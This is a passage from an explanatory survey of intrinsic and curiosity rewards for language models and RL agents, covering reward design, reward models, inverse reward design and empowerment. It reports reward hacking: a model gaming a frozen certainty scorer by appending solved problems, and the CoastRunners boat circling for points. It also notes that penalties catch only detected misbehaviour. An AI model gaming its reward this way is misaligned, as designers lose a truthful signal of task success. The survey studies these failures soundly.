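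For whole answers, a simple measure is how low a probability the model itself assigns to the text. For reasoning paths, researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is meant to capture its meaning, and compare these embeddings. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) first tried sorting embeddings into cells and counting the answers in each. Most answers landed in the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts could not distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

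### CDE: a bonus for uncertainty

Dai and colleagues turned to two signals that don't need embeddings, and called the resulting method curiosity-driven exploration (CDE). The first is the average surprisal of an answer $o$ with $T$ tokens, under the policy $\pi$ that wrote it:

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $q$ is the problem. This is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity. If every token had a probability of 0.82, $B$ would be 0.2, and if every token had a probability of 0.61, it would be 0.5. The full reward is

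$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B(q,o)\right),$$

where $\omega_t$ is a weight that usually falls during training, $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\kappa$ limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward.

Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn −1, $\kappa = 3$ and the other constants are 1. The rewards are then:

| Answer | $B = 0.2$ (more confident) | $B = 0.5$ (less confident) |
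|---|---|---|
| correct | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| wrong | −0.80 | −0.67 |

The unfamiliar correct answer gets the highest reward and the confident mistake gets the lowest. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, the limit on their bonus would also be zero, so only correct answers could earn one.

The second signal needs a critic, a network that predicts the reward an unfinished answer will get. CDE trains several critics on different samples of the data and uses the standard deviation of their predictions as a bonus. Four critics that all predict 0.5 give a bonus of 0, and four that predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give 0.29. This resembles the disagreement rewards described earlier, but the critics predict the reward instead of the next state. Dai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified class of environments, the critics' disagreement approximates the square root of the E3B bonus, which acts like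 a visit count. In their experiments, the disagreement fell steadily during training.

The experiments trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of competition maths problems. Plain GRPO averaged 48.2%, and the perplexity bonus raised this to 50.6%. PPO, which already uses a critic, averaged 46.5%, and using 16 critics raised this to 48.6%. Two critics brought almost no gain, and four did about as well as 16.

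The perplexity bonus also kept the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training. With plain GRPO, this difference was present early in training but gradually disappeared.

### Intuitor: a reward for certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, did nearly the opposite. Their method, Intuitor, rewards a language model for being certain and never checks whether its answers are correct. It measures certainty by how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from treating every token in the vocabulary $V$ as equally likely:

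$$u(q,o) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\; p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big),$$

where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $|V|$ is the number in the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. Intuitor uses this number in GRPO in place of the task reward.

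A reward for certainty is a version of the familiarity reward that Oudeyer and Kaplan classed as intrinsic but did not expect to make a robot explore. Zhao and colleagues reward certainty because language models tend to be less certain on problems they can't solve. A model can also become more certain of its final answer by working through the steps first.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows accuracy on two maths and two programming problem sets. Majority vote means GRPO with a reward for matching the most common answer in the group, whether or not that answer is correct.

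| Training | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) | CRUXEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO with majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on maths and did better on code, although neither model had trained on code. Models trained with Intuitor often reasoned in words before writing a program, which Zhao and colleagues think may explain the advantage on code. The majority-vote result shows that correct answers added almost nothing to the training signal for maths.

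### ExTra: a bonus for different correct answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, reward novelty only in answers that are correct. Their method keeps the embeddings of earlier answers to each problem and of the other answers in the same group. If $z$ is the embedding of a new answer $y$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the stored set for problem $x$, the bonus is

$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\,\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi(x)} \cos(z, z')\Big),$$

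where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. A close paraphrase with a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.05, and a correct answer whose nearest match has a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.4.

ExTra adds this bonus to the advantage after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Suppose all six answers to an easy problem are correct, and three have a bonus of 0.1 and three a bonus of 0.2. Adding the bonuses to the rewards before normalisation would give the first three answers an advantage of −1 and the other three +1, so training would discourage three correct answers. With ExTra, all six advantages are positive, and slightly larger for the more unusual answers.

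This bonus can't help on a problem that the model never solves. ExTra therefore also compares the beginnings of the model's answers, picks the one with the lowest average entropy, and has the model continue from it in a later round. In a test on 600 beginnings of answers to hard problems, low entropy was the best predictor of eventual success among more than 20 measures, although the correlation between entropy and success was weak (−0.23).

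The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on six sets of maths problems. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct, so it also depends on how varied the answers are.

| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| with restarts from promising beginnings | 48.0% | 65.2% |
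| with the novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| with both (ExTra) | 52.0% | 73.2% |

Restarts alone made the answers less varied. Combined with the bonus, they raised pass@16 further, probably because the bonus produced a wider range of beginnings to restart from. ExTra's gains were smaller on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, where pass@1 rose by 1.0 point and pass@16 by 2.6 points.

### Earning the bonus without reasoning better

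A model could earn a high perplexity bonus by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit the bonus to a fraction of the task reward. In the example above, a wrong answer can earn at most −0.67, however strange it is, so it always scores below a correct one.

Their comparison of schedules for the bonus suggests that this limit is not enough by itself. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus, and the variety of the model's output kept fluctuating. Lowering the weight steadily gave 48.7%. The best schedule, which kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly, gave the 50.6% in the main result. The gain of 2.4 points may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers compared the schedules on the same problems that they used for the main result.

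ExTra gives wrong answers no bonus, which removes the incentive to write nonsense. A correct answer could still get a bonus for unusual wording or irrelevant additions if these change its embedding.

Rewarding certainty carries a different risk, since a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having a frozen copy of the original model score the answers. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to each answer. The frozen copy gave that part a very high certainty score, so the reward went up while answers got longer and accuracy collapsed.

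This did not happen when the model in training scored its own answers, as in Intuitor. The model's certainty rose overall but stayed higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and it separated the two better than the certainty of a model trained with GRPO. Dai's perplexity bonus also kept confidence informative, although it rewards uncertainty. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't show which signal keeps confidence more informative.

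Intuitor's stability also depends on how it uses the reward. Intuitor only makes some of the model's own answers more likely than others. When Zhao and colleagues instead adjusted the model's weights to increase certainty directly, the model's performance collapsed.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examines whether raising a model's average certainty keeps improving its reasoning, and proposes using certainty more selectively. Its method compares certainty at several levels across answers to the same problem and turns the comparisons into rewards of 0 or 1. It outperformed existing methods that use only a model's internal signals.

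### Whether the model learns anything new

Even a real gain may mean only that the model more often gives answers it could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. The majority-vote result suggests this, because a vote among the model's own answers contains no outside information about maths. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of such training are still an open problem.

In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers with no reward, by setting every advantage to 1. They liken this to Edward Tolman's work on latent learning, which found that rats learn the layout of a maze before there is any food in it. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems.

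| Model | Before training | No reward | Task reward | No reward, then task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 17.8% | 25.8% | 39.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 28.5% | 30.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 49.0% | 52.0% | 54.8% | 55.6% |

The gains without reward probably come largely from sharpening. Xiong and colleagues' proof assumes that the model producing the answers already favours better tokens than a reference model does. Under that assumption, it isn't surprising that reinforcing the model's choices helps. Some of the numbers are also fragile. They are the best averages from each training run, and most of the 2.4-point gain for the smallest Qwen model comes from a single set of problems.

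An improvement of a few points after training on an internal reward is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Intuitor's results for the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B need the same caution. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, but before training it mostly produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in chat format. Much of the improvement must have come from learning to answer in that format.

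Hu and colleagues answer the sharpening objection with their pass@16 results. They argue that if ExTra only made one already likely solution more likely, 16 attempts would not solve so many more problems. This is good evidence that ExTra's answers are more varied than GRPO's, but it doesn't show that ExTra can solve problems the original model couldn't. Suppose the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Its chance of solving it within 16 attempts is 1.6%. If training raises the success rate to 5% per attempt, that chance rises to 56%, even though the original model could already find the solution. A stronger test would give the original model thousands of attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the original never solves.

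If intrinsic rewards only sharpen what a language model can already do, that may be good enough for a designer who wants more correct answers. It is a bigger problem for the claim that these rewards let a model learn things nobody has shown it.

### How language models choose goals

These methods all add something to training. A different line of research asks whether language models already behave as if they were curious.

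*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August et al., 2026) compares five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions as a goal, guesses its recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order, and sees whether the potion worked. Knowing some recipes makes others easier to guess. Afterwards, the player takes a surprise test on the recipes of all six potions and of two new ones that can be worked out from the rest. Nobody paid the participants to learn the recipes, so their motivation to learn them was largely intrinsic.

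People succeeded on 40% of their turns in the game and got 64% of the six recipes right in the test. They typically learned one recipe after another and then cycled through them, as if to practise. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people in the game but did worse in the test. The models tended to find one easy recipe and brew it again and again. A novelty bonus or a reward for learning progress would discourage this repetition.

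Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but improved considerably when the researchers presented the same game as learning acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also matched them poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main exception, repeated goals and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it learned nearly all the recipes. But its 50 runs were much more alike than 50 people would be.

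Step-by-step reasoning improved performance during the game and narrowed the gap in the test, but it hardly changed GPT-5's choice of goals. Telling models to act like a human participant had little effect. The main conclusions held when the researchers replaced the potions with invented words, and when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen version as the people.

Stronger models have since replaced those in the main comparison, and Gemini's results suggest that more human-like choices can appear as training improves. Some differences from people also don't reflect a lack of curiosity. Many participants tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which meant they didn't have to remember their earlier guesses. No model did this as much, but a model doesn't need to because its input contains all its earlier guesses.

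### Sampling and investigating

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that language model agents do not explore out of curiosity at all. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards in 1991, is among the co-authors. Their argument starts from the fact that a language model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers or searching through lines of reasoning all draw different samples from the same model. None of them changes what the model would predict about the world. On their account, an agent is curious only if it meets four conditions:

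1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves these predictions during the task, using what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take as input.

For open-ended work, they add a fifth condition, which is that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

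One of their examples is an agent that studies a new material. If it generates varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, it is only sampling. A curious agent would work out what each hypothesis predicts for each possible experiment, run the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and use the result to choose the next experiment.

Amayuelas and colleagues criticise CDE by name because its perplexity bonus measures how unusual the model's own text is, not how well it predicts anything outside itself. This is a fair description of the perplexity bonus but not of CDE's other half, the critics it trains. These predict whether an answer will turn out to be correct, which is the only feedback available on a maths problem, and they disagree less as they learn. CDE still doesn't meet the second condition, because this learning happens only in training, not while people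 use the model.

They also consider three replies. The first is that a model already learns within a task, because its predictions improve as its input fills with observations. They accept that this can satisfy the first two conditions, but argue that the model still doesn't choose actions for what it would learn from them, and that it loses the improvement once the observations are no longer in its input. The second reply is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They respond that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, and cite a 2026 study by Leon Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information and then failed to act on it. The third is that reinforcement learning does update a model's weights. They answer that the update comes too late to affect what the agent investigates next.

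The fourth condition is the most debatable. An agent that chose informative experiments all day and forgot the results overnight would be less useful, but there is little reason to think it would be less curious. The third condition is the most important to the argument, and some existing systems already meet it. WorldLLM keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment works, seeks out observations that they predict badly, and revises them. AutoDiscovery records a language model's stated degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search when that belief changes a lot.

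The position paper also proposes tests that don't require looking inside a model. For the third condition, researchers would offer an agent several actions that are equally good for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. The preference should disappear when they remove the agent's intrinsic signal. In the potion game, GPT-5 kept repeating a known recipe, which suggests that it would fail such a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly every recipe, which the game didn't require, but its choices alone don't show whether it picked potions because it expected to learn from them.

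## Intrinsic rewards compared with conventional reward design

A designer can write a task reward by hand, have an agent learn one from people's judgements, or add an intrinsic reward. Each approach involves two difficulties: stating what the designer wants and getting an agent to learn it. These are easy to confuse because either can lead an agent to do the wrong thing, but they need different solutions.

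### The boat that went in circles

Most people would say the goal of the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners* is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

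This is reward misspecification, in which the reward ranks behaviours differently from how the designer would. The agent learned very well, and a better learner might only have found the lagoon sooner.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. If so, the designer could reward finishing and convert the points into a potential-based form. But the designer would still have to specify the intended outcome correctly, which DeepMind treats as a separate challenge.

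A novelty bonus would not have fixed the boat's behaviour. It might have drawn the boat out of the lagoon, and perhaps even over the finish line, because the same three targets soon stop being new. But circling would still have earned more points, so the agent would have had an incentive to return to it as the bonus faded. With a bonus designed to leave the best policy unchanged, that policy would still have been to circle.

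### Rewards written by trial and error

Most designers adjust their rewards until the agent seems to behave well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research groups that described their process worked this way. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found the same for 92% of 24 experts surveyed.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, design a reward in a one-hour session. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, where a thirsty agent can't eat. The agent's score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

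A reward of 1 for not being hungry would have specified the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. The optimal policy was still correct for 83% of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners. With food and water in opposite corners, it was correct for only 47%, so the other 53% of rewards failed to encode the task.

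One participant's reward was −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, although the reward looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, so it has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it is thirsty. If it gets there in time, it earns 2.7 on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 in about 28 steps. Drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

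Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how people choose reward values. Most participants (83%) rated how good each situation was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up its rewards over time. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet still submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state.

How well a reward worked also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning agents did the task with each. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One reward produced a total score of about 232,000 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. Of the 22 participants whose rewards the researchers could compare in this way, 15 had tried and rejected a reward that, with at least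 one standard algorithm, did much better than their final choice.

The bounded-agent account predicts this, since it defines the best reward only for a particular agent. Participants also had an incentive to tailor their rewards to their chosen algorithm and settings, because those whose agents scored highest with them won a $10 bonus. The 53% figure is more worrying, because a better learning algorithm can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The figure comes from one small grid, but harder tasks would presumably leave more room for error.

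*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes catching these mistakes by measuring how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's. The measure can be misleading if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Learning the reward from judgements

People can judge what the agent does instead of writing a reward formula. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a reward model on this feedback while the agent learns from the model's rewards. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

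Reward modeling assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Someone who can't cook, for example, can still tell a good meal from a bad one. If both assumptions hold, people can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.

The agent can still exploit the model's errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) analyses mathematically how a reward model may fit its training data well yet lead to a bad policy once an agent optimises it. A learned reward may also transfer badly. In OpenAI's example, a model trained on many racing games could learn to penalise driving off the road only slightly, which would be a serious mistake where the stakes are higher.

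People may also reward the wrong thing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, warns that training for short-term user satisfaction may encourage behaviour that weakens people's control over their lives in the long run. It found that only a small percentage of conversations were severe cases, but that so many people use AI assistants that there are still thousands of potentially disempowering conversations a day.

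### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the hand-written reward but treats it as evidence of what the designer intended. It builds on the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues studied for limited agents, but it deals with a limited designer, who has tested the reward in a few situations and may have forgotten others.

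Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true reward, and $\tilde{w}$ the weights that the designer wrote down for a training environment $\tilde{M}$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde{w}$ produces there, such as the number of steps on grass. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big),$$

so designers are more likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in training, as judged by what they really want. A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each possible true reward is, given the one it received.

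Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and the training maps contain no lava. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was harmless or deadly, so the reward leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

The robot's route depends on how it plans with this uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a detour takes 8 steps, and a 4-step shortcut crosses one square of lava. If the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely, the shortcut is worth −4 on average and the detour −8, so a robot that maximises the average walks into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case, where the shortcut is worth −14, so it takes the detour.

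In experiments, this robot mostly avoided lava on new maps, while one that optimised the written reward literally often crossed it. The method also reduced reward hacking in a test with two sensors that had always agreed in training. On the new maps, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass, and the robot went to a target that both sensors identified. It could also avoid lava without a lava detector, using 50 measurements of each square. It did worse when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target.

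This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers hope that future robots will ask the designer instead. The model also assumes that designers' mistakes are not systematically biased. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many participants' rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But they also found that most participants judged each situation separately, which is a systematic bias.

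*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a method for finding such mistakes before deployment. The method searches for environments that would reveal the most about the reward the designer intended. In one case, it chose a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the written reward led a simulated self-driving car to crash. This approach recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. The experiments used simulated designers, so human designers might benefit less.

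### Which difficulty intrinsic rewards address

The table compares the three approaches. An added intrinsic reward usually comes on top of one of the others, so it inherits their problems.

| Approach | What the designer supplies | What the agent can exploit | When conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written task reward | a formula for success | differences between the formula and the intention | the formula may reward the wrong things in situations the designer didn't consider |
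| Reward learned from judgements | comparisons, ratings or other feedback | errors in the reward model or the judgements | the model may be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour, but more feedback can correct it |
| Added intrinsic reward | a signal, its weight and usually a task reward | bonuses that don't run out, and any flaw in the task reward | the signal may help the agent adapt or distract it |

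Intrinsic rewards mainly make it easier for an agent to learn. In the Boxes experiment, the designer's objective was correct from the start, and the reward for opening boxes helped the agent learn to get food.

Intrinsic rewards can't repair a wrongly stated objective, because the optimal reward problem takes the designer's objective as given. If the designer had entered the *CoastRunners* score as the objective, the search would have favoured rewards that helped the agent find the lagoon. Meta-gradient methods would have done the same, since they adjust the intrinsic reward to increase the return on the task reward they are given. Motif's hallucinating agents are direct evidence of this problem, since they learned from Motif's reward to survive long enough to exploit a flawed test of success.

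Signals that contain information about what people value are a partial exception. Motif's reward comes from a model trained on human writing. Like a reward learned from people's judgements, it contains evidence about what people want, so it can fill in something the designer forgot to mention. Visit counts and prediction errors contain no such evidence.

### The danger of trying everything

Exploring can also be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that, under one assumption, an agent that explores thoroughly enough will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

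The theorem is about asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as possible from wherever they are, in any environment that a computer could simulate. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap only has to do the best it can inside the trap. The assumption, called "No Heaven", is that the real environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever.

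Suppose an agent tries some course of action only three times, although it keeps having opportunities to try again. Its experience would be the same in an environment that differs only in that a fourth attempt brings maximal reward forever. The agent would never make that attempt, so it would do badly there and is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything.

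If each attempt at an action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. It can avoid this decline only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

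One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

Most theoretical work avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The theorem shows that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can't be guaranteed both to eventually do its best everywhere and to stay safe. It doesn't imply that a novelty bonus will destroy a robot, since it concerns an unlimited lifetime and agents with ordinary bonuses rarely explore as thoroughly as the theorem assumes.

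An agent that weighs exploration against the reward it gives up may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 per step and an option that gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 per step. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the option never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a constant reward of 1 is worth 1, a single attempt at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying. If an attempt at step 100 fails, the probability that the option will never give a reward is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46, which is less than the 0.5 from taking the sure reward.

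An agent called Mentee explores by handing control to a mentor, such as a person. It does this more often when it expects to gain more information, so it uses information gain to decide when to get help, not as a reward. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as its mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's actions.

### When a stand-in outlives its purpose

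An intrinsic reward usually stands in for something else, as opening boxes stands in for eating. An agent may keep pursuing the stand-in even when it no longer serves its purpose. The standard analogy is with humans, who evolved to like sweet food and sex because these tended to lead to surviving offspring, but who still enjoy sweets when they have eaten too much and sex when they use contraception.

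An artificial agent can keep pursuing a stand-in for its intended goal because the stand-in keeps producing reward. In Metoyer's experiment, agents learned to relieve all their simulated needs with a single action, and their success at the task collapsed. A bonus tied to a permanent feature of the environment can cause this problem, but one that fades as the agent learns is less likely to.

An agent can also learn to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal even if the reward is correct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite an agent that earned a reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The coin was always there in training, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. This can happen without any intrinsic reward, so giving up intrinsic rewards would not remove the problem.

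The analogy with evolution has several limits. Evolution can't change an individual's tastes when circumstances change, while a designer can inspect an agent, change its reward and train it further. A designer can also include the true objective in the reward if it is easy to measure, whereas no animal can sense how many descendants it has. The analogy also covers two processes that Steven Byrnes separates in the essay *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021). Evolution selects brains over generations, while reward signals train a brain during its lifetime. Those signals may not reward what evolution selects for, and the animal may not come to want it.

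Byrnes's example of a bird learning to sing shows why stand-ins can be necessary. If the bird gets more reward for better singing, it learns which sounds to make, but it has little reason to practise while it sings badly, which is when it needs practice most. Rewarding improvement would also fail if the bird improves very slowly, because practice would bring little reward even though the bird should continue. According to Byrnes, the bird's brain evolved to send different reward signals to different parts. The part that controls the song gets more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that chooses what to do gets more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

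### A field of reward function design

Byrnes has since called for a research field devoted to designing reward functions. He points out that reversing the sign of the reward in a program that learns Othello would make it an expert at losing, so a tiny part of the code determines what the program becomes. Yet reinforcement learning textbooks devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and hundreds of pages to maximising it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where few researchers interested in AI study the brain regions that produce innate rewards.

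He proposes studying how those rewards lead people, at least sometimes, to feel compassion and follow norms, and using the results to design rewards for AI. Simple rules won't be enough. For example, a penalty for misbehaviour applies only when someone detects it, so it penalises getting caught rather than the misbehaviour itself.

Byrnes contrasted how quickly people learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars that self-driving cars have taken. Two readers replied that people start with years of experience of the world, and that society has redesigned cars and roads to suit them. One concluded that better reward functions are not the main reason people learn faster. Byrnes answered that he had never thought they were, and that he doesn't credit reward functions for what people can do and language models can't. The same reader then doubted that any single reward could stay safe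 under heavy optimisation and argued that training data, oversight and other constraints matter too. Another reader thought the proposal applied equally to language models, where researchers mostly study how existing rewards work and seldom try new ones.

Byrnes would have the new field include curiosity, reward shaping and methods that infer what people want. He doubts that these inference methods solve the problems he worries about most, such as identifying which of an AI's learned concepts, if any, corresponds to human values. Booth and colleagues' results support his view that reward design gets too little attention. But he has not shown that a suitable reward exists, and says it would also be useful to learn that none does.

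### Internalising a caregiver's reward

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models one way that people might acquire values from others. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. A caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square, and each step forward carries a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver leaves. An ordinary agent soon stops going to the green square, because moving now brings only penalties.

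The researchers gave another agent a network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards and supplied the predicted rewards after the caregiver left. This agent kept reaching the square with no measurable loss of performance. It also kept learning when the grids changed from one obstacle to five, and did about as well as an agent that still had the caregiver. In another test, an agent learned to move a boulder so that a second player could reach a goal, and it kept helping after the caregiver left.

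The learned reward can also mislead the agent. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the network on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go in loops that earned high internal reward, and it reached the square less often. They also warn that rewarding the agent for moving the boulder instead of for the other player's success could teach it that moving boulders is the goal.

Once the caregiver is gone, the agent generates its own reward, but that reward is based on the caregiver's judgements. It therefore shares the strengths and weaknesses of a learned reward model, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare it to the models that companies train on human feedback for language models. If the caregiver rewards the wrong thing, the agent will learn to reward it too.

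### Rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment

Empowerment normally measures an agent's own control over what it will observe. An assistant can instead receive a reward for increasing a person's control, without having to guess what the person wants.

*Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to guess the goal might open B by mistake. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Du also tested the idea with people landing a simulated spacecraft. In sample flights, a copilot trained with empowerment slowed and steadied the craft, while one trained without it sometimes swung it the wrong way.

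#### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to language models that suggest code. Long suggestions often include a wrong assumption that the programmer then has to fix, so Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write only the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

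The training data are existing programs. From a random point in a program, the method takes the longest continuation for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{program so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the probability according to a language model and $\eta$ is a threshold. With $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation must have a probability above 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, the first three together have a probability of 0.92 and all four have 0.55, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and stop.

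Predictable text relates to empowerment because it carries little information, so typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. Unpredictability sets only an upper limit on influence, since a variable's name can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

In tests where another language model played the programmer, the method raised the rate of correct solutions by 192% on average compared with ordinary training on programs. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of the code they had accepted from it. They did not find its suggestions significantly more relevant.

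The assistant's suggestions were less frequent than the other model's and about half as long, so some people may simply have preferred fewer interruptions. All the problems came from competitive programming, which often differs from everyday coding. The method trains the assistant to imitate selected text, not to maximise a reward by trial and error. The results are therefore better evidence for empowerment as a guide to good assistance than as a reward in reinforcement learning.

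#### Whose options, and how many

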